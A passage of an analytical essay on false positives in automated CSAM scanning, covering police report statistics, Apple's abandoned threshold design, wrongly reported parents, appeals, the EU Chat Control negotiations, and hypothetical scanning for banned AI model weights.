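Even so, up to 99,375 reports about lawful material reached the German police in 2024, and the European Commission's accuracy claims don't cover the risk of lawful material being reported.

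Even if the literal reading were true, software at the break-even rate could still be very accurate on each item. If companies had scanned 100 billion items from German users in 2024, a number chosen only for illustration, and each of the 99,375 irrelevant reports came from a detector error on one item, the software would have wrongly reported about one item in a million.

### What would settle it

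The reason each report was judged irrelevant is missing. A random sample of 1,000 of the BKA's 99,375 irrelevant reports would be enough to estimate the share for each reason to within about three percentage points. For each report, an officer would note whether the picture showed a child, whether the person's age was in doubt, whether the content was legal only because of German law, and whether the report contained anything to look at. Officers have already judged these reports once, so the extra work would be small.

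The sample could be connected to the detectors if it also recorded what triggered each report (a hash match, a classifier, text analysis or a user's complaint) and whether a person at the company had opened the file. NCMEC already needs to know whether the file was opened before its own staff may look at it. If reports with unopened files were irrelevant far more often than the rest, automatic reporting would be mainly at fault. If the two groups were irrelevant about equally often, human review would be doing little good, or the problem would be a difference between laws that American reviewers don't check.

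In November 2021, ICCL asked the Irish police whether they knew if anyone had viewed the material before it reached them, and which companies had sent the reports that turned out to be false. It had received no answer to either question by the time it published the figures.

German police also receive reports from hotlines in the INHOPE network, which could be compared with reports from automated scanning. The hotlines take complaints from the public, and their staff check whether the content is criminal before passing it on. The BKA received more than 31,000 such reports in 2024, according to Meister. If it published how many of these it considered irrelevant, the figure would show how often German police disagree with trained people when no scanner is involved. The comparison would be rough, because hotlines mostly deal with material on public websites, where there is no private conversation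 to interpret.

Most EU countries do not publish even the share of reports that police can act on, and Denmark, Latvia and Romania each described something different in their answers to the Commission. The Commission's spokeswoman called 75% of reports usable in 2022, but "usable" is another label without a published definition. Irish police classed fewer than 10% as actionable, though a report can be usable without being actionable.

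In September 2026, Rupp, Jünger and other AfD members of the German parliament asked in *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (2026) how many of the 106,353 reports found relevant in the BKA's first check had led to an investigation, a search, a charge or a conviction. They also asked how the BKA keeps the error rate of hash matching low and whether a person checks every match before a prosecution. None of their sixteen questions was about why the other 99,375 reports were irrelevant.

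## Thresholds, human review and the people wrongly reported

By the time police mark a report as irrelevant, the company may have closed the person's account, and strangers may have looked at their pictures. A company can filter out false matches earlier in two ways. It can require several matches before anyone looks at an account, but then it misses people who have only a few illegal pictures. It can also have an employee check each flag, but then a stranger sees private content, most of it innocent if the detector is poor.

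### Apple's threshold of 30

The plan that Apple announced in August 2021 and later withdrew relied on both filters. Before a photo was uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, the phone would have computed its NeuralHash and compared it with an encrypted list of hashes of known CSAM. Apple (2021) intended to include a hash only if child safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it independently, so one organisation's mistaken entry would not have reached anyone's phone.

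The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to each upload, containing a small copy of the photo and the match result, which the phone itself could not read. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photos only after the account had passed a set number of matches, initially about 30. Below that number Apple could not count the matches, because phones would mix in dummy vouchers. Above it, Apple would run a second, different hash on the small copies to catch innocent pictures that someone had altered to imitate a listed one. An employee would then look at the copies, and Apple would close the account and alert NCMEC only if the copies showed CSAM.

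Apple based its threshold of 30 matches on a test that compared 100 million innocent photos with NCMEC's hashes and found three false matches, or about one in 33 million. To be safe, it assumed an error rate of one in a million and a photo library larger than any it stored, then chose a threshold that kept the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. In a public Q&A that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote, Apple gave this as the chance per year. Apple also described its assumed error rate as two orders of magnitude more cautious than the measured one, but the assumed rate is 33 times the measured rate, or about one and a half orders of magnitude higher.

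### The arithmetic of waiting for several matches

Over thousands of photos, small error rates add up to a near-certain false match, but 30 false matches are much less likely than one. If an account holds n photos and the software wrongly matches a share f of them, the expected number of false matches is m = n × f. When f is small and the errors are independent, the chance of at least t false matches is very close to

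P(at least t) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(t−1)/(t−1)!)

The terms after the minus sign add up the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to t − 1 false matches. For a library of 10,000 photos, the formula gives these results:

| Matches required | Accounts wrongly flagged at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 1% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5 | 97% | 1 in 1.2 trillion |
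| 10 | 54% | practically none |
| 20 | 0.35% | practically none |
| 30 | 1 in 4 million | practically none |

An error rate of 1 in 1,000, a thousand times worse than Apple assumed, would give the average account ten false matches and nearly every account at least one. But only about 250 accounts in a billion would reach the threshold of 30. A threshold can therefore compensate for a fairly inaccurate hash.

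At Apple's assumed error rate of one in a million, a threshold of five would have been enough for a library of this size. Apple chose thirty to cover the customers with the largest libraries. With that threshold and the same error rate, the chance of a false flag stays below one in a trillion even for a library of five million photos.

### Photos that resemble each other

All of this assumes that errors are independent, but errors within one photo library often aren't. People take several shots of the same scene, and near-copies get similar hashes. If one shot falsely matches a listed picture, the others probably will too.

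Suppose every account contains one burst of 30 nearly identical photos that either all match or all don't. At an error rate of one in a million, that burst alone would push one account in a million over the threshold, a million times Apple's figure. Among a billion accounts, that is a thousand people. If all 10,000 photos in the earlier example came in bursts of 30, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the average account would still have ten false matches, but about 28% of accounts would reach 30 matches instead of 2.5 in 10 million.

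These are extreme cases, since shots in a burst differ a little and some would fail to match. Counting near-copies only once would also remove much of the problem. But the examples show that the one-in-a-trillion figure depends more on how people take photos than on the hash's average error rate.

Errors can also concentrate on certain people, but this matters less. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several false matches among portraits and none among pictures without people, so someone who mostly photographs faces probably runs a higher risk. If all the errors fell on 1% of accounts, the error rate for those accounts would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. An account with 10,000 photos would then have one false match on average, and its chance of reaching 30 false matches would still be negligible.

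Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*, written about two weeks after Apple announced the plan, objected that a test of about 100 million photos was small, given that people were uploading 4.5 billion photos a day to WhatsApp in 2017. This objection is weak because three false matches in 100 million are enough to conclude that the error rate for photos like those tested is probably below one in 11 million, however many photos people upload.

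The critique's other objection, that images don't all behave alike, is stronger. Apple also tested about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography and found no false matches. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about one in 170,000, six times Apple's supposed worst case. The threshold would still have been high enough for that rate in all but the very largest libraries, provided the errors were independent.

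### What the threshold lets through

Apple's system would not have identified a user with 20 known abuse pictures. It would also have missed some users with more than 30, because the hash misses some copies. Forsyth, a computer vision professor to whom Apple had shown its test results, called the miss rate "moderate" in a short assessment, *Apple’s CSAM detection technology* (2021). He thought the system was nearly certain to catch anyone who tried to store many known pictures.

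What counts as "many" depends on the miss rate, which Forsyth did not state. In Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's test, NeuralHash gave different hashes to 65% of the face photos that should have had the same hash. At that rate, a collection would need about 85 listed pictures to have an even chance of producing 30 matches. The real number would probably be lower, because the test counted only identical hashes as matches, and Apple also planned to accept close ones.

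A threshold of 30 items would have excluded at least nine in ten of the accounts that Google reported for sending CSAM in 2024. According to the European Commission, Google reported 503 accounts that year for sending a total of 1,824 items, under four per account. Since each account had sent at least one item, no more than 45 can have reached 30. In 2023 the threshold would have excluded at least 604 of 635 accounts.

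The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apple, because Google's figures cover what people sent, whereas collections build up in storage. Some of the people with one or two items will have forwarded a picture in outrage or as a bad joke, like those in Meta's study of motives, and many people would think it right to leave them alone. But others may be abusing a child. A single new picture can be the only sign of ongoing abuse, so waiting for 30 makes little sense for classifiers.

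### Why Apple gave up the plan

Apple paused the plan a month after announcing it, following public protests, and dropped it in December 2022. The company gave its reasons in a letter of 31 August 2023 to the Heat Initiative, a child protection group that had complained about the decision. Pitz's article *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* includes the full letter.

Most of Apple's reasons were unrelated to error rates. Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's stored files would give data thieves new openings. He added that scanning for one type of content would create a desire to look for other types and to search other encrypted services, and that a system designed for one government might have to be adapted for the next. In 2021 Apple had promised to refuse any request to add other pictures to the list. Two years later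 Neuenschwander asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity.

Neuenschwander did mention false positives in the letter, writing that scans on other platforms had caught innocent people who had only shared normal pictures of their babies. But Apple had designed the threshold and the human check to address that problem, and Neuenschwander didn't argue that they would have failed. Apple's withdrawal is therefore better evidence about the risk of misuse than about the expected number of false positives.

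### Human review and the father in San Francisco

Under Apple's plan, employees would have seen only small copies of matching photos from accounts above the threshold. A service without a threshold shows its reviewers far more. In *Statement for the public hearing*, Hartmann (2023) told a committee of the German parliament that the EU's proposed scanning law would flag millions of private conversations, pictures and videos, which a large number of reviewers would then have to check. He wrote that a significant part of this material would belong to the most private sphere of people's lives. As head of the prosecutors' unit ZAC NRW, Hartmann would not be expected to oppose detection.

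Review also fails when the reviewer cannot tell why someone took a picture. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen penis to track the problem, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), which calls him Mark. His wife sent the photos to a nurse for a consultation held by video because of the pandemic. Google's software had flagged one of the photos when Mark texted them to his wife, according to Techdirt's *Horrifying*.

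Google disabled his account and reported him. The Independent reports that his losses included more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, among them pictures of his son's first years. He also lost his Google phone service. Google rejected his appeal a few days later without explanation. Meanwhile, its reviewers had also flagged a video he had made.

According to passages of the newspaper's report quoted on Slashdot, within a week of Mark taking the photos the San Francisco police had a warrant for everything in his Google account, including his searches, location history, messages and documents. He learned of this in December 2021, when copies of the warrants arrived by post.

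The police concluded that he had committed no crime, and reached the same conclusion about another father who had photographed his child for medical reasons. In both cases, human moderators had looked at the photos and judged that they broke Google's rules, according to a follow-up report quoted in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*. Neither father got his account back, although one recovered some data that had gone to the police. A mother in Colorado got hers back after four months, but only once the newspaper had raised her case with Google.

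A second reviewer with the same rules and the same photo would probably have agreed with the first. Google could have asked Mark for an explanation before reporting him, but asking first would also warn people who really are abusing children. Once the police had cleared him, Google could have restored his account without that risk.

A low threshold would not have protected Mark either, because he took several photos of the same thing and Google's reviewers also objected to a video. The burst problem occurs with classifiers as well as hashes.

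Nobody knows how common such cases are, partly because few people accused of this crime are likely to contact a newspaper. Google filed more than 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). If one in 1,000 of those accounts belonged to someone like Mark, there would have been more than 270 such cases that year. Jon Callas, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought such errors might be more common than the known cases suggest.

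### Thirteen prosecutors

In North Rhine-Westphalia, a prosecutor can be the one who catches the error. Wilde points out that a prosecutor had to read each of the roughly 2,300 cases of hijacked accounts from 2024 before dropping it.

Thirteen prosecutors do this work. In 2025 they completed about 14,800 investigations, 11,600 against identified suspects and 3,200 against unidentified ones. That is about 1,140 per prosecutor, or roughly five every working day. Wilde says they are working at capacity.

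Review worked for the hijacked users, in that this unit did not open an investigation into any of them. Reviewing the 2,300 cases would take one prosecutor about 48 working days at ten minutes per case, or more than a year at an hour per case.

This time must come to some extent at the expense of real cases, as critics of scanning argue. In his 2023 statement, Hartmann said that investigators were short of staff and equipment, that leads waited in a queue, and that analysing seized devices sometimes took years. But when a prosecutor drops a report on reading it, no device is seized, so the report doesn't lengthen the slowest part of the process. False reports delay real cases most when nobody recognises them as false until after a search.

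### A notice that nobody had checked

Meister reported in June 2026 that the BKA had sent the hosting company Flokinet a mistaken notice without any review. The BKA had collected the two links in the notice automatically, and both led to lawful YouTube videos.

Anyone who had clicked on the links would have noticed the mistake, because the page they pointed to had been offline for half a year. Flokinet's server had only run a program that displays videos stored by YouTube. The company explained this to the BKA on a Monday, within two hours of receiving the notice. The BKA had still not replied a day later, when Meister began asking questions. On Wednesday its press office told him that links to lawful content might have been passed on in individual cases, and on Thursday the BKA told Flokinet to disregard the request.

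The notice did no harm because there was nothing left to delete. But some countries give companies 24 hours to remove illegal material, and a more cautious company might well have deleted content before questioning the notice. The case involved no scanning of private messages, and one notice can't show how often the BKA makes such mistakes. Still, no one inside the agency stopped the wrong notice, and the recipient's correction apparently made little difference until a journalist asked about it.

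### A search that found nothing

For someone wrongly suspected, the worst moment may be when police arrive to search their home. German law requires only an initial suspicion for a search, but a trial requires that conviction be more likely than acquittal. A report from NCMEC can therefore be enough for a search but not for a trial, as it was in LG Regensburg's *Kein hinreichender Tatverdacht aufgrund automatisierter Cyber Tipline Reports der NCMEC als Beweismittel* (2026), a ruling by a regional court in Bavaria.

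The case began with two reports, one from Snapchat about a file in November 2023 and one from Instagram about two files in a group chat in April 2024. The internet connection in the second report belonged to the suspect's father. Police searched the suspect's home in November 2025, 19 months after the later incident, and found nothing. He told them he had received the files in a chat group but never knowingly downloaded them. Prosecutors charged him nine days after the search. A local court refused to open a trial and ordered compensation for the search. The regional court rejected the prosecutors' appeal in July 2026.

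The judges held that the reports showed at most that he had come into contact with abuse material, not that he had meant to possess or share it. The reports could not establish who had used the account or on which device. The judges also tried and failed to find out how the companies gather the data and whether a person checks it. They therefore refused to accept the reports themselves as evidence.

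The ruling means that a person can be searched because of a report that is too weak to justify a trial, and compensated only afterwards. It binds no other court, and the case is not a clear example of a detector error, since the suspect agreed that he had been sent such files.

### Records of people who were cleared

Police may keep data on people even after clearing them without a search. The Irish police kept personal data on the people reported in the 471 reports that they had themselves judged not to be CSAM. ICCL called this unlawful, and Digital Rights Ireland agreed, according to Irish Legal News' *Gardaí retaining data of people cleared of child sex abuse suspicion*. The police told ICCL that they would seek a legal opinion, but the group had not seen one before going public in October 2022.

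The Irish Times reported that Liam Herrick, director of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), said every report went into a database and nothing had been removed from it. He didn't know whether the entries could harm the people concerned, or whether other officers or agencies could see them. RTÉ reported that Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, had been asked to investigate. Neither outlet gives the regulator's response.

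If police keep a record of clearing a family's beach photo, the family can be spared a second investigation when the same photo is reported again. But for that purpose police need only the photo's hash and their decision, not the name of the person who took it. Companies say they keep material for less time than the police do. Google told the European Commission that it keeps detected material for at most 12 months, and Meta and LinkedIn said the same for 2024.

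### Appeals

An appeal to the company is usually the first remedy a user has, and often the only one. Three companies told the Commission about more than a handful of appeals in the EU:

| Company | Appeals in 2023 | Successful | Appeals in 2024 | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (items) | 254,500 | 11,600 (4.6%) | 76,900 | 1,800 (2.3%) |
| Google (accounts) | 297 | 10 (3.4%) | 216 | 19 (8.8%) |
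| Yubo (accounts) | 1,159 | about 50 (4.3%) | 31 | 0 |

Meta restored about one in 22 of the items that users appealed in 2023, but this count doesn't show whether the other decisions were right. Such a table would list Mark's case as an unsuccessful appeal, just like an offender's. Meta's low error ratio would therefore leave out anyone who was wrongly reported and lost their appeal.

Google's figures support the same conclusion. If all 19 accounts that Google reinstated in 2024 were among the 503 it had reported, it reinstated 3.8% of the reported accounts. That is seven times the 0.54% of hash matches that its reviewers did not confirm. The two rates don't necessarily conflict, because Google also uses classifiers and may suspend accounts that it doesn't report. But 0.54% is the false positive rate for hash matches only if the first reviewer is always right, and Google sometimes reverses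 its first decision on appeal.

Restoring a picture or an account doesn't by itself recall a report that has already reached NCMEC and the police. Users in the EU can take a company to court, but the Commission had heard of no one who had done so. In 2023, Hartmann doubted that individual complaints could be an adequate safeguard under the proposed scanning law, because they are so complicated to bring. Companies would then have to protect their users' rights, and he thought their commercial interests made them poorly suited to do so. He recommended a strong, independent oversight body instead.

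## Scanning everyone or scanning suspects

Appeals and oversight come too late for someone a company has already reported. Lawmakers can prevent many false reports by limiting whose messages companies scan, because the choice of whom to scan determines the base rate.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of illegal items and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 innocent ones. If it scans only the messages of people whom police already suspect, and 1 in 100 of those messages is illegal, then a million messages include 10,000 illegal ones. The detector flags 9,000 of these and 990 innocent messages, so about 90% of the flagged messages are illegal. In general traffic, at the base rate in Microsoft's 2024 figures, a million items include fewer than three illegal ones. The detector still flags about 1,000 innocent items, so only 0.24% of the flagged items are illegal.

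The table adds a second detector that also catches 90% of illegal items but is far more accurate on innocent ones.

| Scanned group | False positive rate | Precision | False flags per 1,000 true flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 110 |
| Everyone | 1 in 1,000 | 0.24% | 410,000 |
| Suspects | 1 in 10 million | over 99.99% | 0.01 |
| Everyone | 1 in 10 million | 96% | 41 |

Per million items, each detector wrongly flags practically the same number among suspects as among everyone else. Precision is higher for suspects because many more of their items are illegal. Even a weak suspicion raises it a great deal. For half of the first detector's flags to be right, only about 1 item in 900 has to be illegal, though that is still some 410 times the rate in Microsoft's traffic.

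Limiting scans to suspects therefore matters much more for a poor detector than for a good one. An error rate of one in 10 million is plausible for hash matching with a strict threshold, but no company has published enough data to confirm it. LinkedIn's figures for 2021 imply a rate more than 50 times higher.

A precision of 90% for flagged messages also doesn't mean that nine in ten flagged suspects are guilty, because an innocent suspect who sends 10,000 messages a year would still collect about ten false flags from the poorer detector. Police would have to compare the number of flags. A suspect with 100 illegal messages among 10,000 would have about 100, which is easy to tell from ten.

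### What targeting gives up

Scanning only suspects can't find abuse by people nobody suspects. The share of all illegal items it finds equals the detector's recall multiplied by the suspects' share of those items.

In a hypothetical country, 10 million users each send 10,000 items a year, and 500 of those users are suspects. At the rates above, users send about 270,000 illegal items a year, 50,000 of which come from suspects. Scanning everyone finds about 243,000 illegal items and raises 100 million false flags. Scanning only the suspects raises about 5,000 false flags, 20,000 times fewer, but finds 45,000 illegal items and misses five in six. The figure of 500 is invented, and nobody knows what share of illegal items suspects really send.

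The cases missed this way can be as serious as that of the Swiss childcare worker, whom police suspected only because of an American tip.

Police also need a way to find suspects. The German detectives' union BDK (2026) says that a considerable part of investigations into child pornography begins with reports from companies' detection software, mostly about content in messaging apps, email accounts and cloud storage. Its chairman, Dirk Peglow, argued that fewer reports mean fewer detected cases of abuse. If he is right, targeted scanning depends partly on general scanning, because police would have fewer suspects to target without it.

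The union gave no percentage, so the size of the loss is hard to judge. User complaints and reports about public posts would continue, as the union noted, and so would the hotlines. Breyer's figure that 36% of reports come from private messages is probably the best available upper estimate of the loss, though it doesn't measure the share of rescued children.

The union opposes compulsory scanning, which it considers a serious interference with confidential communication. It wants to keep hash matching as a minimum standard and recommends the American system, in which companies must report suspected cases but need not monitor everyone. But many American reports exist only because companies choose to scan everyone, so a European duty to report would produce far fewer reports unless companies kept scanning.

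### From false positives to "disproportionate"

EU law allows a restriction on a fundamental right only if it is proportionate, which means, among other things, that no milder measure would serve the purpose as well. Opponents of general scanning rarely set out their argument from false positives in full. Pieced together from their statements, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost nothing that people send is illegal.
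2. If companies scan everyone, most flags will therefore be wrong.
3. A wrong flag seriously harms an innocent person.
4. Scanning only suspects would protect children about as well.
5. Scanning everyone is therefore disproportionate.

Illegal items are rare, but less rare on some services than on others. ECLAG (2023), an alliance of child-protection groups, used this difference to defend the Commission's original proposal for compulsory scanning. Under the proposal, companies would first have to assess and reduce the risk on their services, and would have to scan only if a significant risk remained and a court ordered it.

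Such an order would raise the base rate if courts picked the services that offenders prefer. But it could still cover everyone on the service, and the base rate would have to be 410 times Microsoft's before half the flags from the poorer detector above were right. A judge's approval does little to improve precision unless the judge decides which particular people to scan.

The two sides' biggest factual disagreement is over whether most flags will be wrong. In 2023 the IT director of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection replied to scientists' first open letter that the predicted large number of false matches from PhotoDNA had never occurred. The letter had more than 300 signatories at publication, according to Troncoso and Preneel (2023), who defended it against the Commission. A fifth letter followed in December 2026, and Alvy (2026) reported that it had over 650 signatories in a Spanish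 blog post, *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*.

The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) reports that the signatories of the new letter call perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". The published tests support their criticism of the old claim of one error in 50 billion. The tests don't contradict the Canadian reply, because a hash can have a far higher error rate than that and nearly all its flags can still be correct.

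The signatories also warn, correctly, that an error rate of a few per cent would expose the data of millions of people. But hash matching in actual use has a much lower error rate. If it wrongly flagged 3% of innocent items, Google would have needed to scan only about 330 items from the EU in 2024 to produce its ten unconfirmed matches. An error rate of a few per cent is realistic for classifiers that police set to miss as little as possible, such as those of the German prosecutors.

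The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor made a similar distinction in a joint opinion of July 2022. They found that searching private communications for new material and grooming would go beyond what is necessary and proportionate, partly because of the tools' error rates. So the claim that most flags will be wrong holds for new material and grooming, but probably not for known material if companies use a strict threshold, which Amazon did not.

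The harm a false flag does depends on what happens next. The Canadian director pointed out that speed cameras, airport scanners and drug-sniffing dogs also raise false alarms, and that people have responded by building procedures that spare the innocent the consequences. The airport scanner is the best comparison, because real bombs are so rare that nearly every alarm must be false. Passengers put up with these alarms because an officer clears them on the spot within minutes.

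The father in San Francisco had no such chance, and Google kept his account closed even after police cleared him. The director's reply describes how a scanning system could work, but Google's did not work that way in the father's case.

The letter's signatories also warn that attackers could deliberately trigger false matches against innocent users. The Canadian director compared this to setting off a false fire alarm, which societies deal with by punishing the offender, and added that making a false match takes far more work without the hash list. But a false fire alarm doesn't accuse anyone of a crime, and the person who set it off is usually easier to find than the sender of a doctored picture.

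The weakest step in the case for scanning only suspects is the claim that it would protect children about as well. A 2021 study for the European Parliament's civil liberties committee recommended monitoring only people already under suspicion, according to The Progressive Post. That would be less intrusive, but it would find less. In the invented country above, it found only a sixth of the illegal items. Opponents of scanning everyone can reasonably answer that police would have more time for each case without irrelevant reports to sort through. Nobody has measured whether the time saved would make up for the lost tips.

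Judging whether the harm is disproportionate requires comparing it with the benefits, and the official evidence on the benefits is poor. The European Commission concluded in its 2025 report that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate", but conceded that the data were insufficient for a definite answer. Many member states sent their figures late, and some sent only part of them or none. Four of the five companies each gave a single error rate instead of one per technology, and Microsoft gave none. None of the five used the Commission's standard reporting form, which they said had come too late.

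The Commission could hardly have found indications either way with data like these. A representative of the German civil rights group Digitale Gesellschaft made a similar complaint, according to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language summary on the news site anoni.net. Neither the Commission's finding nor the missing data is therefore evidence of whether general scanning is proportionate.

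### A false report against a missed child

One way to compare the two is by how many false reports someone would accept for each true one. With the poorer detector on general traffic, a supporter of scanning has to accept 410 false flags for each true one. In the German police figures for 2024, there were about 0.93 irrelevant reports for each relevant one, a ratio that almost anyone who thinks CSAM is worth investigating would accept.

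A relevant report doesn't necessarily lead police to a child who needs rescuing. Many concern teenagers who filmed themselves, or adults who forwarded a video as a warning or a joke. If one relevant report in 1,000 led police to a child who was still being abused, there would be about 930 irrelevant reports for each such child. The one in 1,000 is only an illustration, since the BKA's published figures don't connect reports with rescued children. A supporter of scanning might well accept that ratio, especially if officers can close most of the irrelevant reports after a glance at a harmless picture, such as a beach photo.

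The harm from a false report varies just as much. An officer's glance is a small intrusion and a house search in front of the neighbours is a large one, so an average of the two would describe neither. Sorting false reports can also delay a case in which a child is in danger, and police may then miss that child. By reducing false reports, a stricter threshold can sometimes both protect innocent people and help police find more children.

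False reports mostly harm people who do not benefit from scanning. Criminal courts face a similar problem and accept that some guilty people go free so that fewer innocent people are convicted. But that principle applies to convictions, and police may search on much less evidence. It is hard to see how a flag that is right once in 411 cases could by itself justify searching someone's home, whereas a match that is right 96 times in 100 could.

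Still, the ratio of false alarms to correct ones can't settle whether companies should scan everyone. Almost all airport scanner alarms are false, yet most people accept the scanners. Some objections to general scanning would remain even if the software never made a mistake. The letter's signatories compare it to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and sends the footage to the police. Such a camera would be no more welcome if it recognised every dispute correctly. The Canadian director instead compares it to a smoke alarm. Scanning on a phone would check only pictures about to be sent, but a smoke alarm doesn't send anyone a copy of what it detects.

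EDRi objects that the proposed law treats every internet user as a potential abuser instead of concentrating on suspects. This objection to searching people without cause applies whatever the search finds. *Fundamental rights assessment of the framework for detection orders*, by lawyers at the University of Amsterdam, concludes that the Commission's original framework was disproportionate and failed to respect the essence, or core, of the rights concerned. If the second finding is right, no benefit could justify the framework, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does not allow a law to override the core of a right.

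The signatories of the December letter also fear that governments could use such a system to detect memes critical of them, and that teenagers would become afraid to send each other intimate pictures. The Canadian director asked where the evidence of such misuse was after about 15 years of PhotoDNA. That question is fair for scanning on company servers but less relevant to scanning on phones, which hardly any company has tried.

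Counting errors can establish which detector is good enough for which group of people and how many reviewers it would need, but not whether searching people without suspicion is acceptable in the first place.

### The negotiations on a permanent law

The Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022. Parliament, the member states' governments in the Council, and the Commission are now negotiating the final text in a trilogue. According to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), the dispute is over whether companies may voluntarily scan all users or must scan suspects.

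Parliament's negotiators insist on searches of individual users for known material only, with a judge's permission, as Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reported. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November, which the French outlet Contexte published first, shows three camps among the governments, all of which would leave scanning to the companies' choice. The anoni.net summary describes them as follows:

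| Position | People scanned | Targets of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Suspects, with a judge's approval | Known material |
| At least nine governments | All users of a service that chooses to scan | Known material, new material and grooming |
| Several other governments | The same | Known and new material |
| Several others | The same | Known material |

If false positives were the only concern, it would make sense to use hash matching, the most accurate kind of detector, on everyone and the less accurate classifiers on suspects, among whom accuracy matters least. Parliament would instead use hash matching on suspects, and the nine governments would use classifiers on everyone, where the base rate is lowest. The governments that want to search only for known material and the detectives' union come closest to supporting hash matching for everyone.

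False positives are not the only concern. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would be illegal and would fail in court. Better detectors would not remove that objection. On the other side, France and Hungary call the inclusion of grooming a red line, even though grooming is the hardest content to detect accurately. Spain's representative cited a Spanish organisation's discovery of more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If those were public posts, companies could have searched for them without any exemption for private messages.

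*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the sixth round of political talks, on 29 September 2026, produced no agreement on private chats. According to a cable, Parliament's lead negotiator, the conservative Javier Zarzalejos, had agreed to compromises that the other groups' negotiators would not support. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, considered bypassing the negotiators and bringing in the leaders of the political groups. According to Contexte, Ireland denied having contacted the leaders.

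End-to-end encrypted content, which the original proposal covered, was provisionally outside the law's scope in late November, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). That became less certain on 1 December, when a leak showed that Ireland had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026). The German Bar Association warned that this could lead to client-side scanning.

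Negotiators are also discussing a package that would keep voluntary scanning and add broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft called it ridiculous, arguing that mass surveillance plus additional measures is no compromise between mass surveillance and targeted measures. Parliament had earlier signalled that it could accept orders alongside voluntary searches, but only if both were targeted. Stefan von Raumer, the Bar Association's president, said that scanning without suspicion doesn't become lawful because companies do it voluntarily. The base rate is also the same whether a company or a government decides to scan, so the arithmetic of false positives doesn't change.

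The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss the Council's negotiating mandate. As of 5 December 2026 there is no deal. Ireland hopes the round on 8 December will be the last. *Chat Control* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish campaign blog, cites an unnamed Brussels source who says that Lithuania, which takes over the chair in January, does not plan to put effort into the legislation. The source also says that governments are discussing whether to give up the larger law if they can make voluntary scanning permanent instead.

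Without a deal, the interim regulation continues until April 2028. It could at least improve the evidence, because companies that scan under it must publish their hits, error rates and false positives from 1 February 2027, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). The Commission's evaluation is due in February 2028.

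## Scanning devices for prohibited model weights

Several treaty drafts, bills and laws would restrict who may build, import or keep certain AI models, but none calls for scanning personal devices for model files. Scanning for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is therefore hypothetical. The same false-positive arithmetic applies as in scanning for CSAM, but the errors would have different causes.

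### What the drafts and laws would restrict

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, has published a draft treaty for the United States, China and other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used in training, but would not ban keeping weights. By the paper's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025, and many of those models are free to download. The paper considers it infeasible to stop people from using them.

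They also reject monitoring consumer computers, which they call "certainly not morally desirable" whether or not it could work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the draft controls AI chips instead.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, co-written by Andrea Miotti, goes further and would commit states to prohibiting the "transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues, so keeping a copy of either would presumably break the rule. But the draft's monitoring article covers only large concentrations of advanced hardware.

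In January 2025, U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would prohibit importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. Someone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine, or both, 404 Media reported in *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. The legislation database AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as proposed, not enacted.

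American policy has since become milder. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes procurement bans and technical defences instead of a general ban. In November 2026 Reuters reported that officials were considering a requirement that companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

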